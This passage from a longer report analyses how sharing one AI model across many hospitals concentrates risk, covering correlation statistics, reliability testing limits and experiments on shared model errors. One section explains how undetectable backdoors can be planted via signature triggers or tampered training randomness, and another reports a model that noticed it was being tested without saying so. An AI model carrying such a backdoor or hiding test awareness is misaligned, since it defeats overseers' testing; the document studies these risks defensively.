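Take *N* sites whose losses each have variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between every pair. The variance of the total loss has two parts. The sites' own variances add up to *N*σ². Each site also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the *N* − 1 others, which adds *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ². The total is *N*σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average loss per site. If the sites were independent, a group of *n* would have an average loss with variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sites:

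*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.01, 200 hospitals spread risk only as well as 67 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.1, only as well as about 10. Adding hospitals hardly helps, because the effective number of independent hospitals can never exceed 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.1, even 2,000 hospitals count as about 10. In the 200-hospital example, the common fault causes nearly all the variation in losses, so ρ is about 0.995 and the whole sector counts as about one hospital.

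Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, found this effect in US flood insurance claims from 1980 to 2006. They correlated yearly claims, adjusted for growth in local incomes, for 500 random pairs of counties. The average correlation was 0.04, and 91 per cent of the correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they correlated the total claims of random groups of 100 counties instead, the average rose to 0.23, and for groups of 500 it was 0.71. Crop losses were more strongly linked and reached a similar level in groups of only 100. When Kousky and Cooke replaced the claims with independent random numbers, grouping did not raise the correlation.

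The amplification was slower than the simplest theory predicts. If every county had the same variance and every pair a correlation of 0.04, the totals for two groups of 100 counties would have a correlation of about 0.8. A likely reason is that a few counties with very large and erratic claims dominate the totals. AI users also differ in size, so the effective number is a rough guide.

Kousky and Cooke also worked out the cost to an insurer. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 claim, and wants to be 99.5 per cent sure it can pay. Assuming total claims follow a bell curve, the insurer needs about $126 per policy if the claims are independent and $911 if ρ is 0.1. The expected claim per policy is $100 in both cases. A supplier's insurer could easily miss a correlation of that size if it had checked only a few pairs of customers.

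Correlations between pairs also do not determine how many sites will fail at once. The separately built triage models with 1 per cent of patients hard, and the channels with a β of 0.1, both have a ρ of about 0.1 if every failure costs the same. Suppose that 200 hospitals face the same kind of patient on the same day, perhaps because of a new infection:

| | 200 separately built models, with 1 per cent of patients hard | 200 models with a common fault (β = 0.1) |
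|---|---|---|
| One given hospital fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two given hospitals fail together | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Effective number of hospitals | About 10 | About 10 |
| Typical bad event | About 20 hospitals fail, 1 time in 100 | All 200 fail, 1 time in 10,000 |

Tests on pairs of models could not distinguish these two sectors, though only the second is likely ever to have no working hospital left.

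Insurers face a similar problem with tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses to occur together even where ordinary losses do not. Kousky and Cooke measure it by calculating how likely one loss is to be extreme when another is, as the threshold for "extreme" rises. Two losses that jointly follow a bell curve have no tail dependence at any correlation below 1, so an insurer who assumes a bell curve also assumes that there is none. In Florida, wind and flood damage are often unrelated because a river can rise without a gale, but a severe hurricane causes both, and the largest wind and flood claims there tended to coincide. AI models might behave the same way, making unrelated mistakes on ordinary days and the same mistake when conditions move outside the data they all learned from. If so, even years of records from ordinary operation would be little help in estimating the chance that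 they fail together.

### A floor that fleet size cannot lower

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 per cent of years. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) used it to study a fleet of AI agents that run on the same model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

In their theorem, each agent's loss has two parts. One part is the agent's own, is independent of the others and averages μ. The other is a common shock that costs each agent an average of *M* and occurs with probability *p*. As the fleet grows, the agents' own losses average out to μ, leaving an average loss per agent of *M* + μ if the shock occurs and μ if it does not. Now take the worst 1 per cent of cases. If the shock is rarer than that, all the shocks fall within the worst 1 per cent and make up *p*/0.01 of it.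 The expected shortfall per agent therefore approaches:

(*M* × *p* / 0.01) + μ

Nothing in this formula depends on the size of the fleet. In the 200-hospital example, *M* is £200 million, *p* is 0.002 and μ is £20,000. The expected shortfall is £200 million × 0.2 + £20,000, or about £40 million per hospital. That is about 95 times the expected loss of £420,000. Without the common fault, a larger sector would be a safer one:

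| Number of hospitals | Average loss per hospital in the worst 1 per cent of years, isolated failures only | The same, with the common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | About £210,000 | About £40 million |
| 2,000 | About £66,000 | About £40 million |
| Unlimited | £20,000 | About £40 million |

The result depends on how many of the worst years the analyst includes. It would be about £4 million for the worst 10 per cent of years and £200 million for the worst 0.2 per cent. The £40 million figure also averages very different years. In one out of five of the worst years, each hospital loses £200 million, while the other four have only a few isolated failures.

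The theorem follows almost directly from its main assumption, that one shock reaches the whole fleet. Nagaraj and Lee simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents and came within 0.4 per cent of the formula, but the simulation checks only their algebra. Their paper is preliminary and its parameters are illustrative. They acknowledge that an analyst may have seen one fleet-wide event or none, so *p* is both the most important number and the hardest to estimate. The theorem also treats *M* as fixed, whereas a hospital's loss depends on how many of its neighbours fail. If only half the hospitals used the shared model, the average loss would fall by at least half, and by more if the working hospitals could help the others. Adding more users of the same model does not lower the floor, but dividing the fleet so that a shock reaches only part of it would.

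Using different models may not be enough where AI agents react to each other. Nagaraj and Lee show that if each agent's behaviour shifts by 60 per cent of the average shift among its peers, the floor is 2.5 times as high. If agents copy each other more under stress, they can fail together even if they share no model. This matters more for trading than for triage, since one hospital's triage model seldom responds to another's. Nagaraj and Lee also treat failures spreading between triage assistants as a minor risk compared with the common shock.

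### A better algorithm and worse decisions

These models all concern failures, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong and the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a ranking from a single vendor. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the vendor's ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the same list and is exposed to the same errors. If both use their own recruiters, the second firm chooses from a separate ranking.

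Suppose that three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. (These figures come from a standard ranking model, the Mallows model, in which each further swap away from the true order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely for recruiters and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm.) The average value of each firm's hire is then:

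| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses recruiters | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both choose it and end up with 61.8, when they could have had 62.1 by keeping their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen for any level of human accuracy, provided two conditions hold. One is that when two equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm picking its candidate second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate.

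The harm disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In this example, an algorithm that ranked the best candidate first 64 per cent of the time would give each firm about 63.5, more than the recruiters could achieve.

The result applies only partly to safety, because it depends on two firms choosing from the same pool. Hospitals that triage their own patients do not compete like this, and a more accurate shared model would improve ordinary care at all of them. The closest match in safety is a second opinion. If a patient's first hospital and the specialist centre reviewing the case use the same model, the review will tend to repeat the first hospital's mistakes, and a slightly less accurate but independent reviewer could catch more of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem concerns the average quality of decisions, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a whole sector would fail at once.

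## What testing an opaque component can establish

In the 200-hospital example, the decision to keep the shared triage model depends on whether the yearly probability of the common fault is above or below 0.0014. Engineers who build flight controls or reactor protection systems do not expect testing alone to answer such questions, even though they understand the systems they are testing.

### Why engineers study the design as well

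Bloomfield and Rushby work through the figures for airliners. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of an aircraft type, which can reach a billion flights. That allows about one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take roughly a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

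Engineers make up for the limits of testing by examining how the system works. They list the hazards, write requirements to control them and turn those requirements into a precise specification. They then show that the program meets the specification and that nothing else in it can do harm. Each step gives a reviewer reason to believe that some kind of fault is absent. If there are probably no faults, failures are probably rare, and a feasible amount of testing can support that conclusion.

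A learned model has no such specification. According to the National Academies report, the training data takes its place but is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety therefore depends on the model behaving sensibly between its examples. Mathematicians can prove a few narrow properties of small networks, such as that slight changes to an image will not alter the answer, but their methods do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler safeguards.

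### How far interpretability has come

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, but its largest teams have become less ambitious. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand how models work and now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, and the company needs help now with investigating unwanted behaviour and catching it as it happens. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

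Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned it. Other methods supported these findings. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true explanations. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

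Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire took a more optimistic view in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in large models. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what even one neuron does, and that neurons may matter in combination. Size may also be an obstacle, as inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest to process each word or word fragment.

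Finding some faults is much easier than showing that none remain. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that examining neurons helps auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A hospital's supplier could use such an audit to catch faults before release. But if Cammarata's sample is representative, about 92,000 neurons in a small, old model have no single main meaning, and a reviewer could not rule out a fault among them.

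### What a failure-free record proves

Suppose that a component fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* failure-free trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability is:

*p* = 3/*n*

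To show that a model mishandles fewer than one patient in a million, a tester needs to try it on about three million patients and find no failures. If the true failure rate were higher than one in a million, a clean record of that length would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The patients must be a random sample of those the model will be used on, and someone must know the right answer for each.

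In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the difficulty of predicting a system's reliability from a period of operation without failures. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has an *n*/(*n* + *m*) chance of running for another *m* hours without failing, so its chance of lasting another *n* hours is only one half. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that assessors can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

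Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines two possible ways to reduce the testing needed to show that software has a very low failure rate. The first is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, but this still takes too much testing. The second is to combine separately written programs. This achieves the expected reliability only if the programs fail independently, and experiments cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates. For example, if two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, independence implies that they fail together once in 100 million hours. Checking that would take about 300 million hours of testing.

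For a shared component, the limit also depends on what counts as a trial. If one event would disable triage everywhere, a year of operation by all 200 hospitals is a single trial, or one sector-year. Ten years without any failures would give these limits:

| Type of failure | One trial | Trials in ten years | 95 per cent upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses sepsis in a patient on heart drugs (two such patients per hospital each year) | One such patient | 4,000 | 0.00075 per patient |
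| One hospital's triage fails on its own | One hospital-year | 2,000 | 0.0015 a year |
| A common fault disables all 200 hospitals | One sector-year | 10 | 0.26 a year |

(With only ten trials, 3/*n* is too rough, so the last row uses the exact formula.)

Ten clean years are therefore consistent with a yearly chance of sector-wide failure as high as 26 per cent. Lowering that limit to the break-even point of 0.0014 would take about 2,100 sector-years. An assessor who counted hospital-years instead would have 2,200 after eleven years and would wrongly conclude that the common fault was rare enough. Even if the common fault had a 1 in 50 chance each year, 14 times the break-even point, the sector would have an 82 per cent chance of ten clean years.

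Pooled experience is much better at revealing scattered failures. If the model missed half the patients whose heart drugs mask their sepsis, the 200 hospitals together would see a missed case about every two days, while a single hospital would see one a year. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

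Many real components lie between complete independence and complete dependence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which a failure makes the next trial more likely to fail too. If the chance of a further failure straight after a failure is λ, failures come in runs averaging 1/(1 − λ), and for small failure probabilities the limit from *n* clean trials becomes roughly:

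*p* = 3 / (*n* × (1 − λ))

If results come in runs of ten, a record without failures provides a tenth as much evidence as it would if the results were independent. With runs of 200, 2,000 failure-free hospital-years put an upper limit of about 0.3 on the annual probability of failure, the same limit that 3/*n* gives for ten sector-years.

Rehearsals can speed up part of this work. A supplier that installs an update on a test system or deliberately overloads its cloud service may find a fault that would have disabled every hospital. But rehearsals count as trials in the formula only if the rehearsed events occur in the same proportions as real ones, and nobody knows what mix of events could disable a whole sector.

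### Adding prior confidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. Normally the assessor must first assign a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when testing produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on these probabilities, which may have little justification.

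Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that there is no common fault. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method considers every set of prior probabilities that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the worst result.

Let θ be the confidence that there is no common fault, and suppose that a fault, if there is one, has a chance *q* each year of disabling the sector. After *n* clean years, the average probability of a sector-wide failure in the next year is:

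(1 − θ) × *q* × (1 − *q*)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

The method uses the value of *q* that makes this largest. A fault with a very high *q* would probably have shown itself already, and one with a very low *q* adds little to the risk. When θ is high, the worst value is close to 1/(*n* + 1), or 1 in 11 after ten years. The results for the hospital example are:

| Prior confidence that there is no common fault | Limit after 10 clean sector-years | Limit if the assessor wrongly counts 2,000 independent hospital-years | Clean years needed to get below 0.0014 |
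|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 0.0018 | 0.00001 | 14 |
| 90 per cent | 0.0037 | 0.00002 | 28 |
| 80 per cent | 0.0080 | 0.00004 | 60 |
| 50 per cent | 0.026 | 0.00014 | 199 |

The cost-benefit test uses the average probability rather than a 95 per cent limit, so prior confidence can replace centuries of operation. For the same reason, the answer depends mostly on the prior. An assessor with no prior confidence gets a limit of 1, which is useless. One who believes only that the common fault has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year, perhaps because every cloud service fails eventually, can never get a limit below that.

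Engineers of conventional systems can base their confidence on the design. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that if there is 95 per cent confidence that a system has no faults, *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* likely. Testing alone would give even odds of another *n*. This allows "bootstrapping", in which a few systems enter service first and their record justifies adding more. Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety, objects that early users bear a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider the practice ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage. Bootstrapping works less well against a fault that all the systems share. Starting with 20 hospitals instead of 200 makes a joint failure less harmful, but if a bad update would disable every user, the failure is just as likely, and each year still adds only one sector-year of evidence.

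It is hard to say what could justify 95 per cent confidence in an opaque model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it probably infeasible to rely on the track record of earlier versions of a machine-learning model, because nobody can explain how the versions differ. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer methods that let evidence from before a change count after it, provided the assessor can assume that the change is an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for retraining, which gave Bloomfield and colleagues' cyberattack detector new errors even as its accuracy rose.

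An interpretability audit could also raise confidence. Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent sure there is no common fault, and an audit would find four out of five such faults. If the audit finds nothing, confidence rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 95 per cent, and the number of clean years needed falls from 60 to 14. The figure of four out of five is the weak point in this calculation. Auditors can measure their detection rate on faults that colleagues have planted, but natural faults may be harder to spot.

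### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These calculations assume that failures happen by chance. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder who controls the training process, could deliberately plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

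Their most general method works on any model and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a private key can produce but a program can check. The supplier adds a step that treats inconspicuous details of the input, such as the last digits of a patient's measurements, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs therefore cannot find any input on which the original and altered models differ. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

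Inspecting the model's code might reveal the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has the model's weights and training data. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The researchers proved this for two simple types of model. In a model based on random Fourier features, the backdoor stays hidden if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which in turn depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In a neural network with a single hidden layer, it stays hidden if it is hard to find a small, fully connected group of points in a large random graph. The researchers left open whether the same is possible with other popular training methods.

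Results published in November 2026 have weakened one family of lattice assumptions. Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* reports that Anthropic's findings lower the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices but have no practical consequences for current security systems. The Fourier-features backdoor relies on general lattices, which lack the structure that the new attack exploits. The signature method needs only a secure signature scheme, which need not use lattices.

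If a sector shared a backdoored model, one key would work at every site, and the attacker would choose when to use it. Years of clean operation would be no evidence of safety, because the trigger never appears by chance. Further training at each hospital might not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature backdoors can survive it. A supplier could prove that it had carried out the original training correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. This would protect a customer who specifies the training method and buys only computing power, but most hospitals also buy the supplier's expertise.

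The theorem does not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. (The sums wrap round at a fixed maximum, like hours on a clock.) To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. Each request looks random, so it has a 15 per cent chance of hitting a bad input, and all three answers are right more often than not. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the correct sum, even if the program gets *x* + *y* itself wrong.

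The same approach works on a machine learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. A triage score that adds points for heart rate, temperature and age might qualify, but a hospital with a rule that simple would have little need for an opaque model. Nobody has shown that the correct answers follow such a pattern when a model reads doctors' free-text notes.

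## Experiments on whether different AI models make the same errors

To test whether different AI models make the same errors, researchers give many systems the same inputs and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the systems failed independently. Testing one model, however thoroughly, does not show whether another would fail on the same inputs. Comparing joint failures in this way goes back to a 1980s experiment with student programmers.

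### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

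Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs. For example, one program written in Virginia failed 323 times, and each time a particular program written in California failed too.

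About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which a programmer can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. For example, more than one student remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and attributed the mistake to a weak grasp of geometry. They also suggested that testing may catch careless slips, which vary between programmers, more easily than misconceptions, which many programmers share.

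Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original claim, which covered one small program, was that engineers could not assume that separate versions would fail independently when calculating how reliable the combination would be. It did not imply that separate versions were useless.

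### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked for versions of the program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

More than half of the accepted programs (27) never failed in a million inputs, a better record than that of the students' programs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, because about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures are chance overlaps with one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. When the programs in each language were analyzed separately, the ratio ranged from 17 to 155.

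In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. The total across all languages was only 429, so the inputs must have been almost the same each time. The most common mistake was again geometrical. The programs had to work out whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be much larger than the smallest one that covers them.

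Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible sets of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a set of three, and 68 per cent of the sets never failed. This is a useful improvement, but if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average set would have failed only about 0.3 times per million inputs. Voting could not help when two of the three programs had the same fault, because the majority was then wrong. Choosing the right agent system helped more than voting did, since every accepted program from OpenAI's Codex ran without a failure.

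The experiment covers a single task, with one program from each combination of agent, model and language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and counted a program as reliable only if it passed all the others. Reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with a vote of three and 0.91 with a vote of five. These gains were 43 and 44 per cent of those they calculated for programs that fail independently.

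Mixing models helped the most. Voting among three programs achieved 27 per cent of the possible gain when one model wrote all three, and 44 per cent when different models wrote them. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97.

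Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but these programs used only overall figures such as the grid's dimensions. Two systems can therefore share an underlying fault even when they fail on different test inputs, and counting joint failures would not reveal it.

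### Wrong answers to exam questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly using multiple-choice answers already collected by two public leaderboards. Two good models will agree on most right answers, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

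Kim and colleagues then estimated how this agreement varied with the models' features:

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Added if they come from the same company | 2 points | 7 points |
| Added if they have the same base architecture | No data | 8 points |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5 points |

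On the HELM benchmark, which includes many of the best-known commercial models, whether two models came from the same company made almost no difference to how often they agreed when both were wrong. Accuracy mattered much more, and the most accurate models agreed most. This is a problem for hospitals, which will all want the most accurate models.

Part of the effect may come from the questions. An accurate model answers the easy ones correctly, so its remaining errors will tend to be on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer or questions where the official answer is wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small study of graduate-level science questions, all four models got the same six of 46 questions wrong, and flawed questions are one possible explanation.

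Shared errors can also reveal undisclosed links between models. On Helm, a Google model called text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Newer experiments have found similar agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as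 often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies were about as strongly correlated as judges from the same company.

### How the baseline can change the verdict

The strongest challenge to these findings comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

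A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and that both are wrong on 80. If only their overall accuracy matters, independence predicts 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40 joint errors, so they fail together twice as often as expected. Now suppose that 200 of the questions are hard:

| Questions | Number | Each model's errors | Joint errors if independent |
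|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 80 (10 per cent) | 8 |
| Hard | 200 | 120 (60 per cent) | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 80 |

The second baseline predicts that the models would be wrong together on 80 questions, which matches the observed number, so there is no excess. If they had been wrong together on 70, the first baseline would have shown a large excess and the second a small deficit.

But the only evidence of which questions are hard is usually how many models get them wrong. Suppose the two models, and all the others in the analysis, learned from a dataset that left out the subject of those 200 questions. The questions then look hard, which hides the gap in the models' training data. If the analyst adds models trained on other data, and these get only 10 per cent of the same questions wrong, the questions no longer look hard and much of the excess reappears.

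Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, but a correlation among them appeared as models from other companies were added. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, the baseline gives each model a 100% chance of failing the questions it got wrong and no chance of failing the others.

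They concluded that the HELM data cannot show whether its models have an unusual amount in common, because too few of the models differ enough from one another. They judged that some of the shared behaviour among the Hugging Face models was real. These models fell into two groups that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave ten benchmarks to 38 models and asked every question five times. To allow for tempting wrong answers, they measured how often the other 36 models converged on the same wrong answer to each question. Pairs of models still shared errors more often than this baseline predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.17 for pairs whose writing had the most similar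 patterns and 0.09 for pairs whose writing differed most. They measured similarity by how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together. This result does not answer Jo and colleagues, because the baseline still uses each model's overall error rate, so two models that both fail on hard questions add to the excess.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. With guesswork removed, only a marginal excess remained, which Ali traced to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Some of the agreement between models on multiple-choice tests may therefore have no equivalent in settings such as hospitals, where models don't choose between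 lettered answers.

### Which baseline suits a safety question

A hospital that wants to use a second model to check the first needs to know how often both will be wrong, whatever the cause. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs. In the example, the second model fails to catch 80 of the first model's 200 errors. If the hospital heard that there was "no excess correlation" and multiplied the two error rates, it would expect only 40. Allowing for difficulty explains the other 40 but does not prevent them, because variation in difficulty itself causes joint failures, as Eckhardt and Lee showed.

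The share of the first model's errors that the second one catches is a more useful figure for the hospital. Here it is 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent. A second copy of the first model would catch none, assuming it always gives the same answer. The hospital can make this comparison without a theory of independence, but it needs a set of cases that resembles its own patients.

The difficulty of the cases matters more to a regulator deciding whether a sector needs more suppliers. If the models fail because patients' notes leave out vital information, a new supplier's model will probably fail too, and better notes would help more. If they fail because they all learned from the same incomplete dataset, a supplier with different data could help. Results from AI models alone may not distinguish these explanations, as the OpenAI example shows. The regulator could also give the cases to experienced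 nurses. If the nurses correctly assess patients whom every model gets wrong, the notes contained enough information and the models share a weakness.

### Whether AI errors pass into human judgement

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers, taken from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Each model gave a probability for every question, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of independent sites, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

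That correlation probably exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If three people each give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical on every toss, although none has made a mistake. Spiro cites earlier research in which the errors of human forecasters had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but a fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions.

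To test whether AI errors had passed into human forecasts, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the AI forecasts. However, the AI forecasts and the crowd's later forecasts both tended to be closer to the truth than the crowd's earlier ones, and crowds normally become more accurate as news comes in. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3 per cent of the way towards the AI forecasts. The 95 per cent interval ran from 2.7 per cent away from them to 7.3 per cent towards them, so the result is consistent with no influence.

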